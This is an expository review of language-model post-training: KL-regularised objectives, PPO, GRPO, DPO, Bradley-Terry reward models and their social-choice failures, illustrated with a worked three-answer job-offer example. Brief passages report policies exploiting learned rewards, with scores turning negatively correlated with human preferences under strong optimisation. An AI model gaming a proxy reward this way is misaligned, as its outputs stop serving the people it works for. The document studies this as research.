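# Reward models, preference pairs, rule-based rewards and group-relative scores: what defines "better" in language-model post-training

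## Background: how judgements of responses become training updates

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, when developers train it to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then make it useful through post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. After that, the model produces its own responses, a person or an automated system rates them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the highly rated ones more probable.

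Those judgements come in several forms. A developer can ask people which of two answers they prefer, which yields a preference pair, or train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict such preferences as a numerical score. A rule can also assign the score, for instance 1 if the final answer to a maths problem is correct and 0 if not. Another language model can grade the answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. A score can also be made relative, so that an answer counts as good only if it scores better than other answers to the same prompt. These terms describe different parts of the training loop rather than rival methods, and a little of the loop's mathematics is needed to show which part each one describes.

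### The loop and the quantity it maximises

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests politely acknowledging the delay, giving a reason and promising a date. Another suggests telling the professor that you were busy. A person prefers the first, so the training step makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Post-training repeats this over many prompts.

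Researchers call the model under training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it π. For a prompt x, the policy gives every possible response y a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A reward r(x, y) assigns a number to each response, and the obvious aim is to maximise the average reward of the policy's responses.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why that aim goes wrong. The policy that maximises average reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on the few that tie for the top. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so the problem lies in the objective and a better reward would not fix it. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent, and they cite cases from translation, summarisation,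 dialogue and code generation. They concede that for some tasks, such as translation, one may want only the best output, but even there a full distribution is worth keeping because it carries information about the model's uncertainty.

The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy π_ref, and to charge the trained policy for moving away from it. The charge is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that were improbable under the reference. With a weight β on this KL penalty, the objective becomes

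$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

where D is the set of training prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from, so a policy that wanders far off is chasing unreliable scores. The penalty also preserves variety.

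This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For a single prompt, move the penalty inside the average, so that the policy maximises the mean of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the mean of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, which is the same as the mean of log[π/(π_ref exp(r/β))]. The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it:

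$$\pi^{*}(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, the best policy is π*. Under π*, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

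Suppose the reference policy gives the blunt reply to the professor 90% of the time and the polite one 10%, and the rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy is polite about 23% of the time. With β = 0.5 it is polite 45% of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.9%. Adding the same constant to every response's reward does not change the optimal policy, because Z(x) absorbs it; only reward differences within a prompt matter. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A response that the reference policy never produces still has zero probability under the optimal policy, whatever its reward. If the reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, the probability of every correct response is multiplied by the same factor, whether it came from a lucky guess or a sound proof, so the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's proportions among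 correct responses.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for whole sequences of an agent's steps. This reading is useful in practice because it distinguishes a reward that defines the wrong target from training that fails to reach the right one.

### From a verdict to an update

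Nobody can compute π* directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Training has to approach it from samples. There is a second obstacle: responses consist of discrete tokens, so the optimiser cannot trace a smooth path from the reward back to the model's weights θ. The policy gradient gets around both. Leaving the penalty aside for a moment, the gradient of the average reward J is

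$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

The second factor is the direction in which to change the weights to make this response more probable, and the reward r sets how far to move them. Only the value of r enters the formula, so the update is the same whether that value came from a person, a network or a unit test. This is why sources of judgement are so easy to swap.

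Raw rewards give a noisy training signal. If every score for a prompt lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the formula pushes up the probability of every sampled response, including the poor ones, and the differences between them only become clear over many samples. Subtracting a baseline, roughly the expected reward for that prompt, reduces this noise. Lambert proves in *Lecture 3* of his course on post-training that the subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged. The baseline multiplies the gradient of the sum of all response probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always one. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

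In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the baseline comes from a critic, a second network that predicts the reward still to come. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for robot control and video games. When PPO is applied to a language model, the critic makes a prediction at every token, so a single score at the end of a response can yield a separate advantage for each token. The critic forecasts the judgement of a response but does not make it. It also requires substantial memory and computation, because it is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well when the only score arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), by researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes both problems and proposes training without a critic.

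PPO's other device is clipping. Generating responses is slow, so developers like to take several update steps on each batch. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps of the plain policy gradient on the same data often changed the policy destructively. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

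$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops improving the objective once the token is 20% more probable than when it was sampled. For a token with a negative advantage, lowering the probability stops helping once the token is 20% less probable. If the policy has moved in the wrong direction, the full gradient still applies. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same method with no limit on its updates averaged −0.39. These results may not carry over to language models. Zeng and colleagues report an argument that gradients in language-model fine-tuning are not noisy enough to need such a cautious method, and simpler algorithms without clipping remain in use.

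Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both compare the policy with an earlier version of itself. Clipping uses the policy that generated the current batch and limits how fast the policy moves, while the KL penalty uses the frozen reference policy and limits how far it moves in total. Lambert observes that developers who train on automatically checkable answers often weaken or drop the penalty, on the grounds that a true reward leaves little to exploit. But the penalty is also meant to prevent the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe, which can happen even when the reward has no flaw. Once β is zero, the closed-form solution no longer applies, and any policy that always gives a correct answer is optimal, even if its answers vary very little.

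### Four choices behind the labels

Each common name for a post-training method covers several decisions that a developer can make separately. *DeepSeekMath* distinguishes some of them, describing each method by its data source, its reward source, and the rule that turns reward into a weight on the gradient. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) instead sorts methods by the assumed link between rewards and preferences, how they restrain the policy, and their data. Four choices matter most for comparing signals: who or what judges the responses, whether the judgement is a score or a comparison, how judgements become update weights, and whether the responses are freshly generated or stored.

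A comparison carries less information than a score because it leaves out how much better one response is. To derive scores from comparisons, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. A reward model fitted to comparisons under that assumption can score any response, including responses that no person has seen.

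Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current policy and offline when they come from a fixed set collected earlier. (PPO departs slightly from this definition. After the first step on a batch, the responses come from a slightly older policy, and the ratio ρ corrects for that.) Offline training is simpler and takes less compute, but it provides no judgements of responses outside the set, even if the policy has begun to produce them. *DeepSeekMath* tested the difference by fine-tuning a small model (1.3 billion parameters) on its own correct answers to maths problems. One version sampled the answers from the starting model and the other from the current model. The two performed about equally early on, when the current model still resembled the starting one, but the version with fresh answers did clearly better later. This timing fits the explanation that a fixed set misses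 responses the policy learns to produce, though the test covered only one small model and two maths benchmarks.

The table shows where four familiar labels fit among these choices. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath*, scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt.

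| Label | Who or what judges | Form of the verdict | How it becomes an update | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based RLHF | A reward model trained on people's comparisons | Score | Advantage from a critic, with clipping | Fresh |
| DPO | Left open; usually people | Comparison | Raises the preferred response against the other, most strongly where the policy has the order wrong | Stored, in the standard form |
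| GRPO | Left open | Score | Advantage relative to the group, with clipping and no critic | Fresh |
| Training on verifiable rewards | An automatic check, such as an answer match or a unit test | Score, often 0 or 1 | Left open; often GRPO | Usually fresh |

The open cells explain much of the confusion. "GRPO" refers to a way of making updates and "verifiable rewards" to a source of judgement, so one training run can use both. DPO is also more flexible than its usual description suggests. The DeepSeek comparison used a correctness rule instead of a person to pick the better response in each pair, and Raheja and Pochhi describe an iterative version that keeps generating new pairs with the current policy. How much each choice matters is an empirical question. Lambert thinks that in most RLHF work the quality of the data and the reward signal matters most, while the algorithm mainly affects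 stability, efficiency and engineering effort.

GRPO removes the critic and uses the group's average score as the baseline instead, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. A common mistake is to say that it also removes the reward model. Zeng and colleagues write that GRPO "does not require an estimated reward model", although their own pseudocode for it takes a reward model's parameters as an input. The original algorithm also takes a reward model as an input. For *DeepSeekMath*, the researchers trained a reward model from their 7-billion-parameter base model and used it to score 64 responses to each question. In an iterative variant, they kept retraining the reward model as the policy changed.

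GRPO's scores can come from any source. *OR Else* (2026) describes GRPO with scores from a reward model, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the same formula with a 1 or a 0 from an answer checker. GRPO can therefore run without a reward model, but so can PPO, which Schulman and colleagues tested on simulated robots and Atari games, where the environment supplied the score. It is understandable to confuse a critic with a reward model, since both are large networks that output a number, and developers often start the critic from a copy of the reward model.

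## Deciding what "better" means when raters disagree

A reward model gives each response a single score, even when the raters it learns from disagree about which response is better. Some rule has to combine their judgements into one ranking, and the choice of rule can change which response ranks highest.

Suppose a user asks whether to accept a job offer, and a language model writes three answers. Answer A gives only a recommendation, B gives the same recommendation with the arguments on both sides, and C lists the arguments without recommending anything. Of the raters, 55% want a clear verdict and rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst. The other 45% distrust an unexplained verdict and rank them B, C, A. So A wins 55% of comparisons with B and 55% with C, and B wins every comparison with C.

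A wins both of its head-to-head votes, so voting theorists call it the Condorcet winner, but B is nobody's last choice. Whether post-training should favour A or B is a question of values, and a developer who uses the standard method has already chosen between them, probably without noticing.

### Fitting one set of scores to two groups

The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model. Written out for two responses y and y′ with scores r(y) and r(y′), its logistic assumption is

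$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a rater who perceives each response's reward plus some random noise and picks whichever looks higher at that moment. If the noise follows the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the logistic function. On this account, a 55% win rate means that two responses are nearly equal and raters often pick the worse one by mistake. In the example, the raters make no mistakes but want different things, and the data don't distinguish the two situations.

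Suppose the developer collects 100 judgements on each pair and finds the scores that make those judgements most probable, as minimizing a reward model's training loss also does. Only differences between scores matter, so C's score can stay at 0. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If the two differed, changing that answer's score could make the judgements more probable. A won 110 of its 200 comparisons, B won 145 and C won 45. Scores of about 0.99 for A, 1.52 for B and 0 for C reproduce those totals.

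| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores rank B first, although A narrowly beat B in the vote. No three scores could match all the observed shares. If A scores higher than B and beats C only 55% of the time, B should beat C less than 55% of the time, but B beat C every time. B ranks first because its unanimous wins over C outweigh its narrow loss to A in the fit.

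If the developer drops C from the comparisons, A comes first, 0.20 ahead of B, even though no rater has changed their mind. Changing how often each pair is compared can also put A first. With equal numbers of A–C and B–C comparisons, A overtakes B once raters see the A–B pair more than 4.5 times as often as either of the others. If the developer draws both answers in each pair from the model, and the model writes A and B equally often, this happens when C makes up less than 10% of its output. So a round of training that only makes C rarer could reverse the order of A and B in the next round of data collection.

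### Three winners for one set of votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the pattern is general. When raters compare all pairs equally often and the scores can take any values, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. In the example, the Borda counts are 55% for A, 72.5% for B and 22.5% for C. The fitting condition makes each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins, and a higher-scoring response always has more predicted wins, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by total wins.

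Neither the Borda count nor a majority vote measures how much people benefit. The table shows two versions of each group's utilities for the three answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters' rankings are identical in both.

| Version | Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible majority | Majority (55%) | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| | Minority (45%) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| | **Average** | 0.55 | **0.945** | 0.27 |
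| Committed majority | Majority (55%) | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| | Minority (45%) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| | **Average** | **0.685** | 0.335 | 0.18 |

If the majority is flexible, it loses almost nothing when it gets B, and the minority gains a great deal. If the majority is committed, it loses most of its benefit with B, and the minority hardly gains. Both versions produce the same comparisons, so no method that uses only comparisons can choose the better answer in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, any deterministic learning rule gets the order of average utilities wrong for some population.

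Bradley-Terry can rank the wrong answer first even when majorities and averages agree. In the committed majority, the majority on every pair prefers the answer with the higher average utility, but Bradley-Terry still ranks B first.

How much a developer should worry about disagreement between raters depends on its kind. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people's departures from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses, then under mild conditions the fitted reward model ranks responses in the same order as their average utilities. Careless rating may roughly fit that description, but disagreement between groups with different needs does not. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid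 programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This helps most users slightly but does a lot of harm to the students who needed the grant.

The Borda count makes this kind of loss likely because it replaces each rater's utility for a response with the response's position in that rater's ranking, so strong preferences get no extra weight. But this has a benefit, because a system that caters to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, according to the same paper.

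Borda counts also reward misreporting. Members of the majority in the example could claim to prefer C to B, so that B wins fewer comparisons with C. Once about 64% of them do this, A comes first, as they wanted. Paid annotators may have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users rating a public product might.

### Tests borrowed from voting theory

Fitting a statistical model makes sense if raters are all trying to estimate the same truth. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argue that when disagreement is legitimate, developers should judge reward-learning methods by the standards voting theorists apply to voting rules. Their first test, pairwise majority consistency, requires that if the majority preferences on all pairs form a single ranking, the method outputs that ranking, provided the reward model can represent it. Bradley-Terry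 fails this test in the example because the majorities give A, B, C and it gives B, A, C. The second test, Pareto optimality, is weaker and requires only that when every rater prefers one response to another, the final ranking places the preferred response higher.

Bradley-Terry passes the Pareto test when each response can have any score, because it then ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, which passes. But a reward model must compute scores from features of the text, which limits the scores it can give. Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry can fail both tests when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The same is true of a broad family of methods that minimise a convex loss on score differences, so swapping one standard loss for another does not fix the problem.

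A fitted Bradley-Terry model can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers it. Suppose answers differ in two features. The majority likes both, the second much more, while the minority dislikes the first and is indifferent to the second. One answer, c′, is almost a copy of another, c, with slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. The majority prefers c′ because the gain in the second feature outweighs the loss in the first, and the minority prefers it because it has less of the first. But the fit depends mostly on comparisons among answers that differ widely. In this construction, those comparisons lead the model to give the first feature a positive weight and the second almost none, so c′ scores below c.

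Their alternative adapts Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win. It considers only the responses that some weighting of the features could put first, and gives first place to the one with the most wins. It then fills second place the same way, and so on, never contradicting a unanimous preference. It passes both tests and runs in polynomial time. Ge and colleagues say that the work is theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods. The method also assumes fixed features, whereas fine-tuning a whole network changes them.

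Later work is somewhat closer to practice. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm whose rankings violate the two axioms less often than those of linear Bradley-Terry, on both synthetic and real preference data. It leaves non-linear reward models to future work. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a way to reweight the Bradley-Terry loss so that it is robust to clones (near-duplicate responses). Clones matter because ten paraphrases of C would give B ten easy wins.

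### How much average benefit a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much utility users can lose under an alignment method, which cannot be judged from a failed axiom alone. A method's distortion is the best average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means users may get, on average, half the utility they could have had.

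Unlike the rigid raters in the example, each rater in the paper chooses probabilistically. A rater has private utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley-Terry rule, preferring y to y′ with probability σ(κ(u(y) − u(y′))). The constant κ, which is the same for all raters, sets how reliably they pick the response they value more. (The paper calls it β, which this report already uses for the KL weight.) When the utility gap is as large as possible, a rater picks the response with higher utility 73% of the time at κ = 1 and more than 99% of the time at κ = 5.

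This randomness helps, because people who care more choose more consistently. A developer who could put the same question to one person many times would recover that person's utilities. With a single comparison from each anonymous rater, much of the information disappears, since the logistic curve flattens and a strong preference counts for less than its due. Even with unlimited raters, no method can guarantee a distortion below

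$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is 1.08 at κ = 1, 2.53 at κ = 5 and close to κ/2 beyond that. The proof builds a population in which a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from the rest, while everyone else gets a little from every response except that one. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits evenly. The special response has the highest average utility, but the data look like coin flips and cannot reveal which response it is.

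Standard RLHF does worse than this minimum, as does DPO, which is equivalent to it in this setting. With no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy, their distortion is at least about κ for large κ and at most the square of the expression above, or 6.4 at κ = 5. With a limit on the KL divergence, it can grow exponentially in κ. This can happen when raters compare a response very often but the reference policy almost never writes it. The A/B/C example can go wrong in the same way. If the policy can hardly ever produce C, the choice is effectively between A and B, yet their scores depend heavily on how each fares against C. With a committed majority, B then ranks first and users lose half the available benefit.

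These are worst-case results, and they rest on disputable assumptions, above all that one person's utility of 0.5 means the same as another's. The exponential result also requires a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference policy generates. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the two match, so their result is a stronger warning to developers who reuse comparisons of other models' outputs than to those who collect new comparisons of their own model's outputs.

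### Nash learning from human feedback

One method does reach the minimum distortion, with or without the KL limit. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single score with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. For A, B and C it would learn 55%, 55% and 100%. With enough data, these probabilities don't depend on how often each pair was compared, whereas Bradley-Terry scores do. A preference model can also represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that score-based models can't represent such cycles, which may well occur in real feedback.

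Training then looks for the policy with the best win rate against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each submit a response and the preferred one wins. When one response beats every other, as A does, the equilibrium is to always give that response, and adding or removing C makes no difference. When preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium mixes responses. Munos and colleagues give an example of such a cycle with three types of people in near-equal numbers. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, a policy trained on a reward model always gives the same response, and a tiny shift in the population switches it to another. The Nash policy gives the three responses 34%, 34% and 32% of the time, and these proportions change smoothly as the population shifts. Munos and colleagues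 consider the Nash policy better aligned with diverse preferences, though each user still gets a response at random.

In practice, both players' objectives also include a KL penalty, which makes the equilibrium unique. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this equilibrium with the quantal response equilibrium of economics, where players favour better options without always choosing the best. If the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1, the equilibrium is about 55% A, 41% B and 4% C.

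Nash learning has the weakness of majority rule. With a flexible majority, Nash learning without a penalty gives everyone A, for an average utility of 0.55, when B would have given 0.945. The Borda count chooses B for that population. The distortion results compare guarantees, so they do not imply that Nash learning serves every population better.

The method needs only a small change to the training loop. The current policy writes one response, an opponent (a blend of the current and reference policies) writes another, and the preference model's estimate minus one half replaces the advantage. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO with two responses per prompt has the same reward term up to constants. In larger groups, win rates within the group would favour A or B depending on how often C appears.

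The experimental evidence is thin. On a summarisation task, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge, the best Nash variant beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons, while a variant in which the policy played against itself won 48.9%. Munos and colleagues say they did not intend the experiment to establish superiority, partly because the two approaches relied on different learned models. The experiment also used a single automated judge, so it could not test how the method handles disagreement between people, which is its main attraction.

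All of this assumes that everyone gets the same policy. If the system could tell the two groups apart, it could give A to the majority and B to the minority, raising average utility from 0.945 to 1 with a flexible majority and from 0.685 to 0.775 with a committed one. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns such a policy from one comparison per user. The algorithm extends the best possible distortion bound to every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. On people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Rating coffees is quite different from rating open-ended text, and the paper's experiment on written answers used ratings generated by a language model. The developer also has to know which groups each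 user belongs to, both in training and in use. If group membership reveals nothing about preferences, the worst-case bound is no better than before.

### Choosing raters, questions and pairs

Most developers will keep fitting one set of scores to all raters' comparisons, so what "better" means will depend a good deal on how they collect the data.

Recruitment is the most obvious influence on the result. If each pair is compared equally often, A's fitted score exceeds B's only when more than two-thirds of raters support A, so a pool with 70% support for A gives a different winner from one with 55%. A developer who recruits raters from existing customers, like the company in the Pell Grant example, is choosing whose preferences decide the winner.

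Instructions can create disagreement even among like-minded raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters were told to choose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data and one on both. They then checked how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The helpfulness model did so 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%, but the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The combined model had to average over both instructions because nothing in its input indicated which one a rater had followed.

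The simplest remedy is to record the instruction and train a separate model for each one. If nobody recorded it, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a range of scores for each response, wider where judgements conflict, and using a value from the bottom of that range. Their best version cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. They scored existing responses and did not train a chatbot against the new scores, so the effect on a finished system is untested.

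The answer format matters too. Their analysis counts a tie as half a win for each side. If a flexible majority, with utilities of 1 for A and 0.9 for B, could declare a tie, B would score 72.5% against A instead of losing. A forced choice records the majority's slight preference as a full vote for A. Asking how strongly people prefer one response could separate the flexible majority from the committed one. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical utilities by least squares recovers the average. But raters must use the scale in the same way, and anyone who wants more influence can exaggerate.

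In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) propose generating a large pool of responses for each prompt and labelling only the pairs from which the developer can learn most about how to improve the final policy. They do this because a model can generate extra responses cheaply, while human labels are expensive. They prove upper and lower bounds on the policy's shortfall that depend on the choice of pairs in the same way, and report that their selections made better use of labels than common alternatives on film reviews and on Anthropic's dataset.

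Their theory assumes one true reward and raters who follow Bradley-Terry. Under that assumption, the choice of pairs affects only how quickly the estimate approaches the truth. When raters disagree as they do about A, B and C, it also affects what the estimate converges to, and a selection rule designed to save labels may change the winner. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley-Terry scores to users' choices between anonymous models and shows new and highly ranked models more often. This is less of a concern with a preference model, because extra comparisons of a pair only make the estimate for that pair more precise. Brodkey and colleagues use this by pairing a response from the current policy with a random alternative. In their bounds, the number of comparisons needed then grows with the number of responses instead of the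 number of pairs, a factor of 9 instead of 45 when there are ten responses.

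## Training a reward model and optimising against it

Training requires a score for every response the policy writes, including those no rater has read, so developers use a reward model to supply the scores. To build one, a developer takes a language model, replaces the output layer that predicts the next token with one that produces a single number, and trains the model to give the preferred response in each pair the higher number. The developer holds out some pairs to check the scores, then trains the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

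### How the pipeline developed

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues took the existing idea of learning a reward from comparisons and made it work with modern neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or write a formula for, such as a robot's backflip. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. A network learned a reward that predicted their choices, and the policy trained on that reward while more comparisons came in. About an hour of feedback was enough for the backflip. Collecting comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

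Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to language models that summarise Reddit posts. They started from a model that could already write summaries and added a randomly initialised layer with one output. If raters preferred y_w to y_l for the prompt x, the loss for a reward model with weights φ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\varphi)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\varphi(x,y_w)-r_\varphi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

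The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the preferred response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model assigned to the wrong choice, so pairs it already orders correctly and confidently have almost no effect on training.

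A mislabelled pair does the most damage when the model is confident and right. Christiano and colleagues addressed this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either choice then never falls below 5%, so no single label can add more than about 3 to the loss.

People preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate those references.

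*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, extended the pipeline to general requests. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data because the same response appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also let them run the model only once per response. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training a larger one could be unstable. After PPO with a KL penalty, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

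*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes PPO as still the standard algorithm for the last step, although many developers now omit its critic.

### What the scores can and cannot mean

Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the score of every response to another doesn't change the loss, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and the constant cancels. The comparisons therefore determine score differences within a prompt, but not how scores compare across prompts. Zeng and colleagues make the same point formally, stating that no unique reward maximises the likelihood of the data unless the reward of some reference response is already known.

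Developers set the zero point of the reward scale by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted all scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero, and the InstructGPT researchers did the same with responses their labelers had written. Either choice fixes one constant for the whole dataset and leaves the levels of individual prompts as arbitrary as before. Differences in score between prompts reflect how the network happens to generalise, even though the scores look comparable, because no rater judged whether a good poem deserves a higher score than a good bug fix. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about whole domains. If raters compare code only with other code, the data provide no basis for comparing code with anything else.

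This is harmless when training the policy, since only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt affect the optimum. It matters when a developer uses the same scores for another purpose, such as filtering a dataset. A rule such as "keep every response that scores above 2" could discard all the responses to one prompt and keep poor responses to another.

Even within a prompt, the data may not determine the scores. If raters had compared only B with C, and B had won every time, the loss would keep falling as the gap between their scores widened, so no finite pair of scores would fit best. The classical condition for a finite best fit is that a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. A, B and C meet it because C sometimes beats A, A sometimes beats B, and B beats C. In real datasets, by contrast, most responses appear under one prompt and in a handful of comparisons,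 so the network has to rely on what it has learned from similar text. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that existing theory about regression with neural networks doesn't directly cover this case, where a single network scores all prompts and responses and the predicted probability comes from comparing two of its outputs.

Evidence from summarisation is mixed on how well this extrapolation works. Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model, trained on Reddit posts, on summaries of news articles. It agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, about as often as the labelers agreed with one another. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. But on pairs of summaries written by policies already trained on human feedback, the reward models agreed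 with people only 62% of the time. Under very strong optimisation, the scores of an early version became negatively correlated with human preferences, an extreme case of overoptimisation.

### The optimal policy for A, B and C

The fitted scores for the three answers about the job offer were 0.99 for A, 1.52 for B and 0 for C. If the reference policy produces each answer a third of the time, the closed-form solution gives the following policies.

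| β | A (verdict only) | B (verdict and arguments) | C (arguments only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 72% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | almost 0% |

With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the policy's odds between two answers equal the odds that the reward model predicts for a vote between them, about 1.7 to 1 for B over A. Setting β to 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, about 200 to 1. The policy then almost always gives B rather than A, although 55% of the raters preferred A.

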